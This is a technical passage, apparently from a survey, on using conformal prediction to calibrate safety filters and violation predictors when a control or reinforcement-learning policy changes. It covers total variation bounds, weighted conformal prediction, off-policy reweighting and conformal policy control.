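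If the label instead records whether the car crashed later in the drive, the second factor also depends on $\pi$. For example, suppose a car is ten metres from an obstacle and drives straight on. The old task policy always swerved at six metres, and 1 per cent of these drives ended in a crash. A new policy swerves later, and 30 per cent end in a crash. Any weight based only on state and action is the same for all the old cases with this state and action, so reweighting them leaves their crash rate at 1 per cent.

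| What changes | Mix of states and proposals | Label: the backup policy can still prevent a violation | Label: a violation follows under the policies now running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Changes | Stays valid | Can change |
| Threshold | Changes | Stays valid | Can change |
| Backup policy | Changes | Can change | Can change |
| Other road users' reactions | Changes | Can change | Can change |

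A designer who retrains the backup policy therefore needs new labels, whichever kind the critic uses. Even with a fixed backup policy, the recoverability label stays valid only if the critic's input includes everything that affects recovery. For example, if drivers behind the car have learned to expect sudden braking and now keep further back, the same position and speed may be safer than the old label indicates.

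*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates a predictor of violations for OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model. The predictor's error bound held in 86 per cent of cases under familiar conditions, but in only 42 per cent when the predictor scored actions proposed by another model, π0-FAST. The paper concludes that each new model needs its own calibration, although the test doesn't separate the effect of different proposals from that of different behaviour afterwards.

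### A safe system that calibration makes unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed a system that is always safe during calibration and always unsafe once the calibrated margin goes into the controller. Its state is a single number $x$, which must not fall below zero and starts at random between 0 and 1. According to the designer's model, a command $u$ changes $x$ at the rate $u$. The true rate is

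$$\dot{x} = -(1+x)\,u$$

The model therefore gets the sign of the command's effect wrong. A positive command raises $x$ in the model but lowers it in reality. The error has magnitude $(2+x)|u|$, so it grows with the size of the command.

During calibration, the controller gives a constant command of −0.3 for 2 units of time. This raises $x$ throughout, so every run is safe. The model's error is largest at the end of the run, where it equals

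$$0.3\left(1+(1+x_0)\,e^{0.6}\right)$$

for a run that starts at $x_0$. These largest errors range from about 0.85 to 1.39, and 90 per cent of them are below 1.34. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin $r$ is therefore 1.34. This is the exact quantile, so more calibration data would not help.

The margin now goes into a filter based on a control barrier function, a function that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. Such a filter picks the command closest to the one the task policy proposes, but limits how quickly the function may fall. Here the function is simply $x$, and the filter requires

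$$u + \gamma x \ge r$$

where $\gamma = 0.5$ sets how quickly $x$ may approach zero. The proposed command of −0.3 fails this test for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so the filter replaces it with $1.34 - 0.5x$. In the model, this positive command moves $x$ away from danger. In reality, it pushes $x$ down at a rate of at least 1.34, and every run leaves the safe region. Even a run that starts at $x = 1$ takes only about 0.63 units of time to reach zero.

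The model's error at the start of each run is now between 2.5 and 2.7, about twice the margin. It has grown because the margin makes the filter use larger commands. Any positive margin makes the filter push $x$ down whenever $x$ is close to zero, whereas with a margin of zero the filter would never give a positive command and the system would stay safe.

A reversed sign is an extreme fault that an engineer would probably notice, because even in the calibration runs the error is at least twice the rate of change that the model predicts. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also ran less extreme tests. In one, a simulated robot moved through a maze of 17 round obstacles, using a model whose errors were largest near the obstacles. A margin calibrated only once covered the error in 66.8 per cent of runs, against a target of 90 per cent, although every run was still safe. In another test, with an inverted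 pendulum, calibrating once worked well. Losing the guarantee therefore does not always cause violations, but the designer cannot tell from the calibration data alone whether it will.

### How far the miss rate can rise

The size of the shift limits how much the miss rate can increase. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Missing a hazard is an event. If the calibration hazards come from a distribution $P$ and the new ones from $Q$, then

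$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)$$

where $\delta$ is the target miss rate. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive the loss for this simple case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound, which also allows the cases to depend on one another:

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}\bigl(R,\,R^{(i)}\bigr)$$

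Here $R$ is the list of scores of the $n$ calibration hazards and the new hazard, and $R^{(i)}$ is the same list with the new hazard and the $i$-th calibration hazard swapped. If the hazards are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so every term is zero. If they are independent, each term is at most $2d_i - d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of the $i$-th hazard and the new one.

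The general bound is useful when a calibration set mixes data from several policies. Of 199 hazards, 180 might come from the current policy and 19 from an older one whose hazard distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from the current one. Each of the 19 then adds at most 0.19 to the sum, which increases the bound by $19 \times 0.19/200$, or 1.8 percentage points, so a target of 2 per cent becomes a guarantee of 3.8 per cent.

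For larger shifts, the bound is often too loose to use. When the share of hazards from narrow alleys rises from 10 to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.4. In the earlier example, this shift raised the car's miss rate from 3.8 to 11 per cent, but the simple bound allows it to reach 43.8 per cent. The problem is worst for strict targets because the distance is added to the target. A distance of 0.01 turns a target of 0.1 per cent into a guarantee of 1.1 per cent, eleven times as high.

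In practice, the loss of coverage can be modest. Barber and colleagues tested standard conformal prediction on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. The prediction intervals contained 85.2 per cent of outcomes, against a target of 90 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the data to restore exchangeability, the figure rose to 89.9 per cent. A shift can also reduce the error rate, and they point out that one cannot predict the direction without further assumptions.

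Designers can rarely calculate the distance for a new policy. Before deployment, they have no data from it. Even afterwards, as Correia and Louizos note, estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the probability densities of both distributions. Two finite samples of continuous states almost never share an exact value, so comparing them directly gives a distance of 1 even if the distribution has not changed.

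The true distance can also be 1 after a trivial change. If a controller's successor steers slightly differently in every state, for example at 10.1 degrees instead of 10, the two controllers have no state-action pair in common. Zhou and colleagues include a total variation term in their theorem, but they say they assume it rather than estimate it.

Comparing scores instead of states and actions can make the distance much smaller, because a slight change in steering usually changes the score only slightly. Feldman and colleagues likewise apply the bound only to the distribution of error states, since the cause of the shift doesn't matter for their alarm. But comparing scores does not help in the control-barrier example, where the scores before and after the change do not overlap, so their distance is also 1.

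*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the share of scores below any one threshold. This distance is usually smaller and much easier to estimate from samples, and it suffices because the filter only checks which side of a threshold the score is on. In one of the paper's examples, the loss allowed by the total variation bound approaches 2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the new bound still makes a 90 per cent guarantee possible. But using the new distance to bound a miss rate requires labelled hazards from the new policy, and with enough of those it is simpler to recalibrate.

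### Calibrated switching followed by a fresh test

Tabbara and colleagues avoid estimating the shift by calibrating the point at which the filter switches to the backup policy, then freezing it and testing it on new episodes. Their simulated car has to overtake a vehicle ahead and avoid an oncoming one within 200 steps, without leaving the road. The task policy drives forward at a steady speed regardless of the other vehicles. Without the filter, 46 per cent of runs ended in a violation.

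They trained five critics, each with its own backup policy, that differed only in their networks' random initial weights. Calibration used one state from each of 10,000 drives with the filter set to switch at a learned value of zero. The table gives the results at $\alpha = 0.06$, with 50 trials for each setting. The correction is the amount the calibrated filter subtracts from every learned value. It is measured in tenths of the simulator's unit of distance, and the road is two units wide.

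| Critic | Correction | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| None (task policy alone) | – | 46% |

Every filter was safer than the task policy alone, but violations were more common with larger corrections. This comparison can't show that large corrections cause violations, because a critic that badly overestimates safety gets a large correction, and the backup policy trained with that critic may also be poor.

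Changing $\alpha$ for the same critic is a better test. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a larger correction, so the filter switches earlier and should allow fewer violations. In the experiment, violations did not fall steadily as $\alpha$ got smaller. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials is partly responsible. With one violation in 50 runs, the true rate could be as high as 9 per cent, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 11 violations and one.

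Their other explanation is the shift caused by the new threshold. The backup policy had trained mainly on states where the task policy was about to enter the unsafe region. With a stricter threshold, the backup policy takes over while the other vehicles and the road's edges are still far away. Few such states appeared in its training, so it may steer badly in them. A stricter threshold can therefore cause violations that a looser one would have avoided.

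Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five critics into one filter, which accepts a proposed action if at least one critic's corrected value is above zero. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy of the critic with the highest corrected value. Violations occurred in 4 per cent of runs when the filter reselected the backup policy at every step, and in 6 per cent when it kept its first choice until the task policy could resume. The filter did nearly as well as the best single critic, without requiring anyone to know in advance which critic that was. But its calibration guarantee is weaker. Each corrected value may have a 6 per cent chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the five is too high could be as much as 30 per cent.

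The second stage tests the frozen filter on fresh, independent episodes and counts violations. If $k$ of $N$ episodes contain violations, Tabbara and colleagues describe the probability of a safe episode with a $\text{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1)$ distribution. In their derivation, they choose $\alpha$ after seeing $k$, which the rank argument doesn't allow. The fifth percentile of this distribution is still a valid lower bound at 95 per cent confidence, because it equals the exact binomial bound.

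The test episodes for this bound come from the switched policy, so the old calibration states don't have to resemble the new ones. The episodes' starting states only have to follow the same distribution as in deployment. But a designer who tightens the threshold after a disappointing result needs new episodes to test the new filter. During reinforcement learning, the task policy may change after every batch of data, and a fresh test after each update would usually be impractical.

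## Reweighting old calibration data for a new policy

Reweighting avoids a new test after every policy update by reusing the old calibration hazards and giving more weight to those the new policy is more likely to meet. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this and keep the guarantee, using a method called weighted conformal prediction. The designer must know how much more or less common each case is under the new policy than under the old one.

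### The weighted rank argument

Suppose the calibration hazards are independent draws from a distribution with density $p$, and the new hazard comes from one with density $q$. The likelihood ratio $w(z) = q(z)/p(z)$ is how much more common hazard $z$ is under the new distribution. Now someone shuffles all $n+1$ hazards. If $z_i$ is the new one, the density of the whole set is

$$q(z_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(z_j) = w(z_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1}p(z_j)$$

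The product on the right is the same whichever hazard is new, so it cancels, and

$$P(z_i \text{ is the new hazard}) = \frac{w(z_i)}{w(z_1)+\dots+w(z_{n+1})}$$

If the two distributions are the same, every weight is 1 and each hazard has a probability of $1/(n+1)$, as in the ordinary rank argument. Tibshirani and colleagues call cases weighted exchangeable if their joint density is the product of a weight for each case and a factor that does not depend on the cases' order.

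The filter accepts a proposal with score $s_{\text{new}}$ and weight $w_{\text{new}}$ only if

$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_{i:\,s_i\le s_{\text{new}}}w_i}{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}\le\delta$$

Only the lowest-scoring hazards would pass this test if they were new, and their weights make up at most a fraction $\delta$ of the total. The new hazard is therefore one of them with probability at most $\delta$. With equal weights, the rule gives the same threshold as before. Tibshirani and colleagues write the rule as a weighted quantile of the nonconformity scores, with the new case's weight placed at infinity, the worst possible score.

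The threshold varies between proposals because each proposal's own weight counts towards the share. With 99 calibration hazards of weight 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, a proposal of weight 1 passes if it scores below the fifth-lowest hazard. A proposal of weight 5 makes up 5/104 of the total weight, or 4.8 per cent, so it passes only if it scores below all 99 hazards. A proposal of weight 10 makes up 10/109, or 9.2 per cent, which exceeds $\delta$, so the filter must refuse it whatever its score.

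The same thing happens to the car that moves into narrow alleys. Of 200 calibration hazards, 180 come from wide streets and 20 from alleys, but half of the new hazards will come from alleys. The weights are again 5/9 for a street hazard and 5 for an alley hazard, and they sum to 200. A proposed action in an alley adds its own weight of 5, so it holds 5/205 of the total, or 2.4 per cent. This is above the target miss rate of 2 per cent, so the filter refuses every action in an alley. To accept any, it needs at least 245 calibration hazards in the same proportions, five times the 49 it needs without a shift.

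### From policies to weights

The weights only have to be right up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels. The density of hazards is the density of all proposals, multiplied by the chance that a proposal is a hazard and divided by the overall share of hazards. If the label records whether the backup policy can still prevent a violation, the chance of a hazard at a given state and action is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio of the new hazard density to the old. The overall share of hazards may differ between the policies, but it only changes the weights by a constant factor. The designer can therefore use the likelihood ratio of all proposals as the weights, without knowing how common hazards are under the new policy.

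For a single decision in a situation that the policy does not influence, the weight is the ratio of the action probabilities:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. If the old controller logged its probabilities, this weight is exact.

A car's earlier actions influence where it is now, so at a later step the weight also needs the ratio of the state distributions:

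$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\pi'}(s)}{d_{\pi}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The designer can estimate the first factor, which is unknown in advance, by training a classifier to tell states of the new policy from states of the old one. If the classifier gives a state a probability $\hat p$ of coming from the new policy, the estimated ratio is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, again up to a constant. The states need no labels, but someone has to run the new policy to collect them, in a simulator or under a cautious provisional filter. With a provisional filter, the estimate describes the states reached under that filter, and the car may reach different ones once the calibrated threshold replaces it.

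The third case is a whole drive. The probability of a drive is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and leave

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The product doesn't need to be estimated if the action probabilities are known. It also works for labels that record whether the car later crashed, because it includes the actions taken after the decision. Weights on single states and actions cannot correct these labels.

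Reweighting does not help much with a change of threshold. If the old filter refused an action that the new one would accept, the old drives record the backup policy's command at that point, but not what would have happened after the refused action. Old drives can substitute for new ones only up to the first decision on which the two filters differ, unless one policy could have picked the other's command by chance.

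### How many cases the weights leave

If a few calibration cases hold most of the weight, the threshold depends on those few. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 200 hazards from streets and alleys are worth about 72 by this formula.

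Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated its prediction intervals on another quarter, and sampled test cases from the rest in a way that deliberately shifted their distribution. Against a target of 90 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 per cent of the shifted cases, weighting with the true likelihood ratios covered 90.8 per cent, and weighting with ratios estimated by a classifier covered 91.0 per cent. Coverage varied more between trials with weighting than with ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data. When they cut the unweighted calibration set to the effective sample size of the weighted one, coverage varied by nearly the same amount, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

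The effective sample size falls sharply when whole drives are reweighted. Suppose both policies add random noise to their steering, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, but the new policy steers 0.32 degrees further left on average. The logarithm of each step's ratio is then normally distributed with a variance of about 0.1. Over $T$ independent steps, the variances add up to $0.1T$, and the effective sample size is about $n\,e^{-0.1T}$.

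| Steps per episode | Effective size of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3,679 |
| 30 | 498 |
| 50 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.45 |

The effective sample size computed from a real sample is never less than 1. A theoretical value of 0.45 means that the drives that matter most under the new policy are so rare under the old one that 10,000 episodes probably contain hardly any of them. At 100 steps, it would take about 1.1 million episodes to give an effective sample size of 49, and to calibrate a miss rate, all 1.1 million would have to contain a hazard.

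Weights on single states can vary much less than weights on whole paths. The ratio of state distributions is the average of the path products over all old drives that reach the state, so differences between the routes cancel out. This helps if the two policies still visit mostly the same states. But if a steady pull to the left takes the car into another lane, the state ratio becomes extreme too.

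When hazards are scarce, a designer may also want to avoid splitting them between training and calibration. In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) apply likelihood-ratio weights to a method that scores each case with a model trained on all the others. This method uses every case for both purposes, but it requires training many models, and the guaranteed bound on the error rate doubles from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$.

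### Missing cases and wrong weights

The guarantee requires that the old data could have contained every case the new policy can produce. If the old policy never enters alleys, a proposal to enter one has infinite weight and accounts for all of the total weight. A filter with the correct weights would refuse that proposal, so cases missing from the old data would lead to refusals but not misses.

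Estimated weights don't give this protection, because a classifier may well output a finite ratio for a state unlike any in the old data. In the wing-section test, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which means an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues clipped its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Clipping caps the estimated ratio at 99 and keeps the calculation stable, but it also removes the infinite weights that should make a filter refuse.

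The size of the error in the weights limits the damage. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, extended a result of Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès to policy changes and proved that the coverage falls short of its target by at most

$$\Delta_w = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat w - w\bigr|$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimated weight and the average is over the old data. If both sets of weights average 1, this is the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply.

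In the alley example, suppose a designer clips the weight of 5 to 3. The weights then imply that 37.5 per cent of new hazards come from alleys instead of 50 per cent, so $\Delta_w$ is 0.125. With a target miss rate of 2 per cent, the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 14.5 per cent. The actual miss rate may be far lower, but the designer can't tell from the bound. For example, if the filter uses a single threshold and misses alley hazards ten times as often as street hazards, the miss rate rises only from 2 to about 2.5 per cent.

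Doubly robust methods reduce the dependence on the weights by adding a second model, which predicts the outcome from the case. Jin and Egami (2026) use such a method in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* to decide which people should receive a treatment. They limit the probability that a new person is both treated and worse off than without treatment. Their rule has the same form as the weighted filter. It computes a weighted rank for each new person and treats them only if the rank is at most $\alpha$.

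The weights they use depend on how treatment was assigned. In a randomised trial where everyone has the same chance of treatment, they need no weights. If the chances differ between groups but are known, they use weighted conformal prediction, and the guarantee is exact for any sample size. In observational data, doctors or patients chose the treatment, so the probabilities have to be estimated. The probability of harm still falls to the target as the data grow if either the estimated treatment probabilities or the outcome model converges to the truth.

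Even if both models converge slowly, the excess harm shrinks much faster than the error of either. Roughly, two models that are each off by 0.1 leave an excess of around 0.01. This helps a designer who doubts the estimated weights. But the guarantee no longer holds if both models are wrong. The method also assumes that everyone had some chance of either treatment, so it can't make up for missing cases.

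### Tests on data from another policy

Most experiments with policy weights come from off-policy prediction, which uses data from one policy to predict what would happen under another. The simplest setting is a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, takes one action and observes the outcome. Taufiq and colleagues predict the range of outcomes before the new policy has picked its action. Their weight therefore has to average over actions:

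$$w(x,y) = \frac{\int P(y\mid x,a)\,\pi'(a\mid x)\,da}{\int P(y\mid x,a)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,da}$$

where $x$ is the situation and $y$ the outcome. This requires a model of the outcomes, $P(y \mid x,a)$. A safety filter has an easier task because it already has the proposed action and can use the plain ratio of action probabilities.

They tested the method on synthetic data with four actions and 5,000 calibration cases, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. The table gives averages over ten runs.

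| Method | Coverage, same policy | Coverage, largest policy change | Interval length, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, no weights | 90% | 85% | 9.0 |
| Conformal, estimated weights | 90% | 91% | 10.0 |
| Conformal, true weights | 90% | 90% | 9.6 |
| Sampling from the outcome model, no calibration | 90% | 87% | 8.3 |
| Reweighted distribution of all outcomes, one interval for every situation | 89% | 94% | 43.1 |

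The estimated weights came from the same outcome model that gave 87 per cent coverage when used directly, so calibration made up for some of the model's errors. On a second dataset, with relevance scores for recommended websites, weighting kept coverage between 89 and 91 per cent. Without weights, coverage there rose to 96 per cent as the difference between the policies grew, because the predictions were wider than necessary.

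Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, avoid the outcome model by selecting cases instead of weighting outcomes. Cases can't be selected simply by drawing an action from the new policy for each old case and keeping the case if the two actions match, because this gives the wrong mix of actions. If the old policy brakes in 90 per cent of cases and the new one in 50 per cent, the matches are 45 per cent of cases with braking and 5 per cent without, so braking still makes up 90 per cent of the cases kept.

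They draw the comparison action from an auxiliary policy instead, with probabilities proportional to $\pi'(a\mid x)/\pi(a\mid x)$. In the example, this policy brakes with 10 per cent probability. Matches with braking then make up 9 per cent of all cases, and matches without braking another 9 per cent, which is the new policy's mix. Situations where matches are more likely are now overrepresented, and weighted conformal prediction corrects for that. If the old policy's action probabilities are known, the coverage guarantee is exact for any sample size.

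A simulation with 500 calibration cases tested random and deterministic new policies, each with a correct and a faulty outcome model. This method reached its target coverage in all four settings. Weighting like that of Taufiq and colleagues fell short of the target when the outcome model was faulty, and the obvious selection method fell short when the new policy was random.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* also extends the selection to several decisions in a row, keeping a case only if the actions match at every stage. The braking example keeps 18 per cent of cases after one decision, and would keep about 0.02 per cent after five similar decisions. Even if the two policies are identical, only about 0.1 per cent of cases remain after ten decisions, because the auxiliary policy picks between two actions at random. The paper offers a version that weights all cases by their chance of selection,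 which wastes less data but still involves products of ratios.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) shorten the product of ratios in the weight in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*. They predict the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards, in tasks without a fixed end. For each calibration state, they add up the rewards of the next $k$ steps and estimate the later rewards with a learned model, so the weight contains one estimated state ratio and only $k$ action ratios. They draw calibration segments with probabilities proportional to these weights and apply the ordinary conformal rule to the sample. They do not use weighted conformal prediction because the new case's weight would depend on steps that have not happened yet.

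As the calibration set grows, coverage falls short of the target by at most

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w-w| + \sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W_1]}$$

where $L$ bounds the density of the return, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\bar W_1$ measures the error of the learned return distribution in the worst state. A larger $k$ shrinks the second term but makes the weights harder to estimate. At a discount of 0.8, going from one step to five reduces the second term by about 36 per cent.

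One of their tests used a system with two states and 400 recorded trajectories of 30 steps. The old policy switched states with probability 0.4 from the first state and 0.8 from the second, and the new policy with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7. For every $k$ from 1 to 5, coverage was close to the 90 per cent target, while intervals taken directly from the learned model covered too little. A policy change this small reduces the effective sample size by at most about 26 per cent over five steps. Over 100 steps, the same change would reduce it by a factor of between 59 and 429.

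The bound doesn't carry over directly to a safety critic. It assumes that the return has a density, but a return that counts violations has none, since it is exactly zero in every safe drive. However, Gan and colleagues report coverage near the target on Mountain Car, a benchmark with discrete returns, so the method may work even when this assumption fails.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, use weights in the opposite direction. They search for better treatments and require that a new treatment is rarely much worse than standard care. Nobody observes how the same patient would have done under standard care, so they calibrate an upper bound on that outcome. If another policy collected the calibration data, each case gets a weight of

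$$w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{standard}}(x_i)}{\pi_{\text{calibration}}(x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the treatment given. If the patients change, for example because the trial moves to a hospital with older patients, the weights are estimated density ratios. The search can change its treatments as often as it likes without affecting the action ratio, because standard care stays the same. A safety filter benefits in a similar way from labels tied to a fixed backup policy, although the designer still has to estimate the ratio of state distributions.

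### When the calibration data also shaped the policy

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new policy does not depend on the calibration cases. If the agent has trained on them, it may have learned to avoid those hazards and to take dangerous actions that resemble none of them. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this dependence feedback covariate shift. The chance of a given outcome for a given case stays the same, but the distribution of new cases depends on the calibration data.

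The rank argument can be repaired by asking what would have happened if calibration case $z_i$ had been the new one. The training data would then have contained the actual new case in its place, and training would have produced a slightly different policy. The weight of $z_i$ has to use that policy:

$$w_i = \frac{\tilde p_{D_i}(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of case $z_i$, $D_i$ is the data with $z_i$ removed and the new case added, and $\tilde p_{D_i}$ is the input distribution that training on $D_i$ would produce. With these weights, the coverage guarantee holds for any sample size.

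In general, the method retrains the model once for each combination of a calibration case and a possible label for the new case. A safety filter only has to consider one label, "hazard", but with 199 calibration hazards it would still need 199 training runs for each proposed action. For simple models such as ridge regression, a formula replaces most of this work, but deep reinforcement learning has no equivalent.

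Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on protein design. They trained a model on 96 to 384 fluorescent proteins, used it to pick a new protein that should glow brightly, and computed an interval for its brightness. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage stayed close to the 90 per cent target and never exceeded 92.4 per cent. Where the search moved furthest from the training data, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness and were therefore useless to the designer. In those settings, ordinary weights that left out the feedback often gave even wider intervals. The two kinds of weights become more similar as a single case has less effect on the resulting policy, so the difference may be small for an agent trained on millions of steps.

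Keeping the calibration cases out of training takes much less computation. The new policy then depends only on the training data, so ordinary weights are valid again. In a second test, on proteins from a virus used in gene therapy, the researchers calibrated on 10,000 held-out cases and again came very close to 90 per cent coverage. At the strongest setting, though, more than 17 per cent of the new proteins got an infinite interval, which would make a safety filter refuse the action.

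Holding out data solves the problem for only one round. In the next round, the agent trains with a filter whose threshold was set using the calibration data, so the resulting policy depends on the hazards in that data even though the agent never trained on them directly. The designer can either collect a new calibration set each round or account for the whole history of rounds.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show how to account for the history. They return to the shuffled set of cases and calculate directly how likely each case is to have come last. Let $F_i$ be the joint density of the data, added up over every order in which $z_i$ comes last. Then

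$$P(z_i \text{ came last}) = \frac{F_i}{F_1+\dots+F_{n+1}}$$

These probabilities replace the normalised weights, and the guarantee holds for any joint density, however strongly the cases depend on one another. The probabilities are hard to compute because the designer has to know the relevant parts of the joint density, and because 42 cases can come in about $10^{51}$ orders.

If the first $n$ cases are independent and the agent picks each later one, many orders have the same probability, so the number of terms after $t$ rounds falls to $(n+1)(n+2)\cdots(n+t)$. With 32 initial cases and ten rounds, there are still about $5\times10^{15}$ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore include only the $d$ most recent rounds. With $d = 3$ there are 68,880 terms, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

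In one experiment, a neural network proposed proteins for ten rounds, starting with 32 cases for training and 32 for calibration. With $d$ of 3 or 4, the approximation kept coverage at or above the target in every round, while coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with weights for a single round of feedback. The approximation also worked well over 70 rounds of active learning, in which the next case to be labeled is the one the model is least sure about.

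In all these tests, the agent picked each new case directly, with probabilities that the researchers knew. But a car's next state also depends on the road and the traffic, so researchers would have to estimate the probabilities in the formula, which would introduce errors. Some intervals in the protein tests were infinite because the agent had moved too far from its earlier data. Prinster and colleagues obtained finite intervals without losing coverage by limiting how far the agent's choices could shift.

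## Limiting the policy change so that the guarantee carries over

Reweighting takes the new policy as given and fails when that policy is too far from the old one. The designer can instead limit how far the policy moves. Reinforcement learning methods have long done this with trust regions and divergence penalties, which keep each new policy close to the last. But the size of the trust region has to be tuned, and it has no fixed relation to the number of violations. Conformal policy control and iterative policy updates both base the permitted change on calibration data.

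### Capping the new policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose violation rate is already within the designer's tolerance $\alpha$, and a new policy $\pi$ that training has made better at the task. They blend the two with a cap $\beta$:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) = \frac{\min\{\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}}{\psi_\beta}$$

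Here $x$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $\psi_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The blend equals the safe policy when $\beta$ is low enough that the cap applies to every action, and the new policy when $\beta$ is high enough that the cap applies to none.

Suppose a car chooses between the main road and a shortcut at the start of each trip. The safe policy takes the shortcut on 10 per cent of trips and the new policy on 80 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the capped values are 0.2 for the main road and 0.1 for the shortcut. They add up to 0.3, so the blended policy takes the shortcut on 0.1/0.3, or a third, of trips.

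Rejection sampling lets the car follow the blend without computing $\psi_\beta$. The car draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi\}$, and draws again if it rejects the action. In the example, it always accepts the main road and accepts the shortcut one time in eight. If $\beta$ is below 1, drawing from the safe policy instead leads to fewer rejections. Rejection sampling matters most for models that generate sequences, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all their possible outputs.

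### Searching from cautious to aggressive

The designer wants the highest cap that keeps violations within the tolerance, without having to try any cap on the road. The data come from the safe policy. Each old case gets the weight $w_i = \pi^{(\beta)}(a_i\mid x_i)/\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$, and a cap passes if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i + w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i$ is the loss in case $i$, $B$ the largest possible loss and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight that the next case could have. This is the rule of conformal risk control with weights added.

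Suppose the car made 1,000 trips under the safe policy and crashed on 9 of 900 main-road trips and 10 of 100 shortcut trips. With $\beta = 1$, each main-road trip has a weight of 0.74 and each shortcut trip a weight of 3.33, so the weighted crashes total 40. Adding 3.33 for the unknown next trip and dividing by the total weight of 1,003.3 gives an adjusted risk of 4.3 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent tolerance.

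| Cap $\beta$ | Trips by the shortcut | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe policy) | 10% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 8 (new policy) | 80% | 8.9% |

The search starts at the safe policy and raises $\beta$ until a value fails. Here $\beta = 2$ fails, so the designer uses $\beta = 1$. A finer grid would have allowed a $\beta$ of about 1.3.

Estimating the risk of many candidates and deploying the boldest one that looks safe would be a mistake, because this favours candidates whose estimates are too low by chance. A search that moves from cautious to bolder candidates and stops at the first failure never reaches later ones that would pass only by chance.

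The cap also prevents the infinite weights that can make a reweighted filter refuse everything. When all the data come from the safe policy, no weight can exceed $\beta/\psi_\beta$. Strict tolerances still require a lot of data, because the method counts the unknown next case as a violation. With a tolerance of one in 1,000, letting any action become ten times as common requires at least 9,990 old cases, even if none was a violation.

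### The guarantee and its stability term

Conformal risk control normally requires that more caution never raises the loss. In policy control, the loss of an old trip does not depend on $\beta$, because whether the car crashed is already settled. The cap only changes each trip's weight, and the weighted average can rise and then fall as the cap changes.

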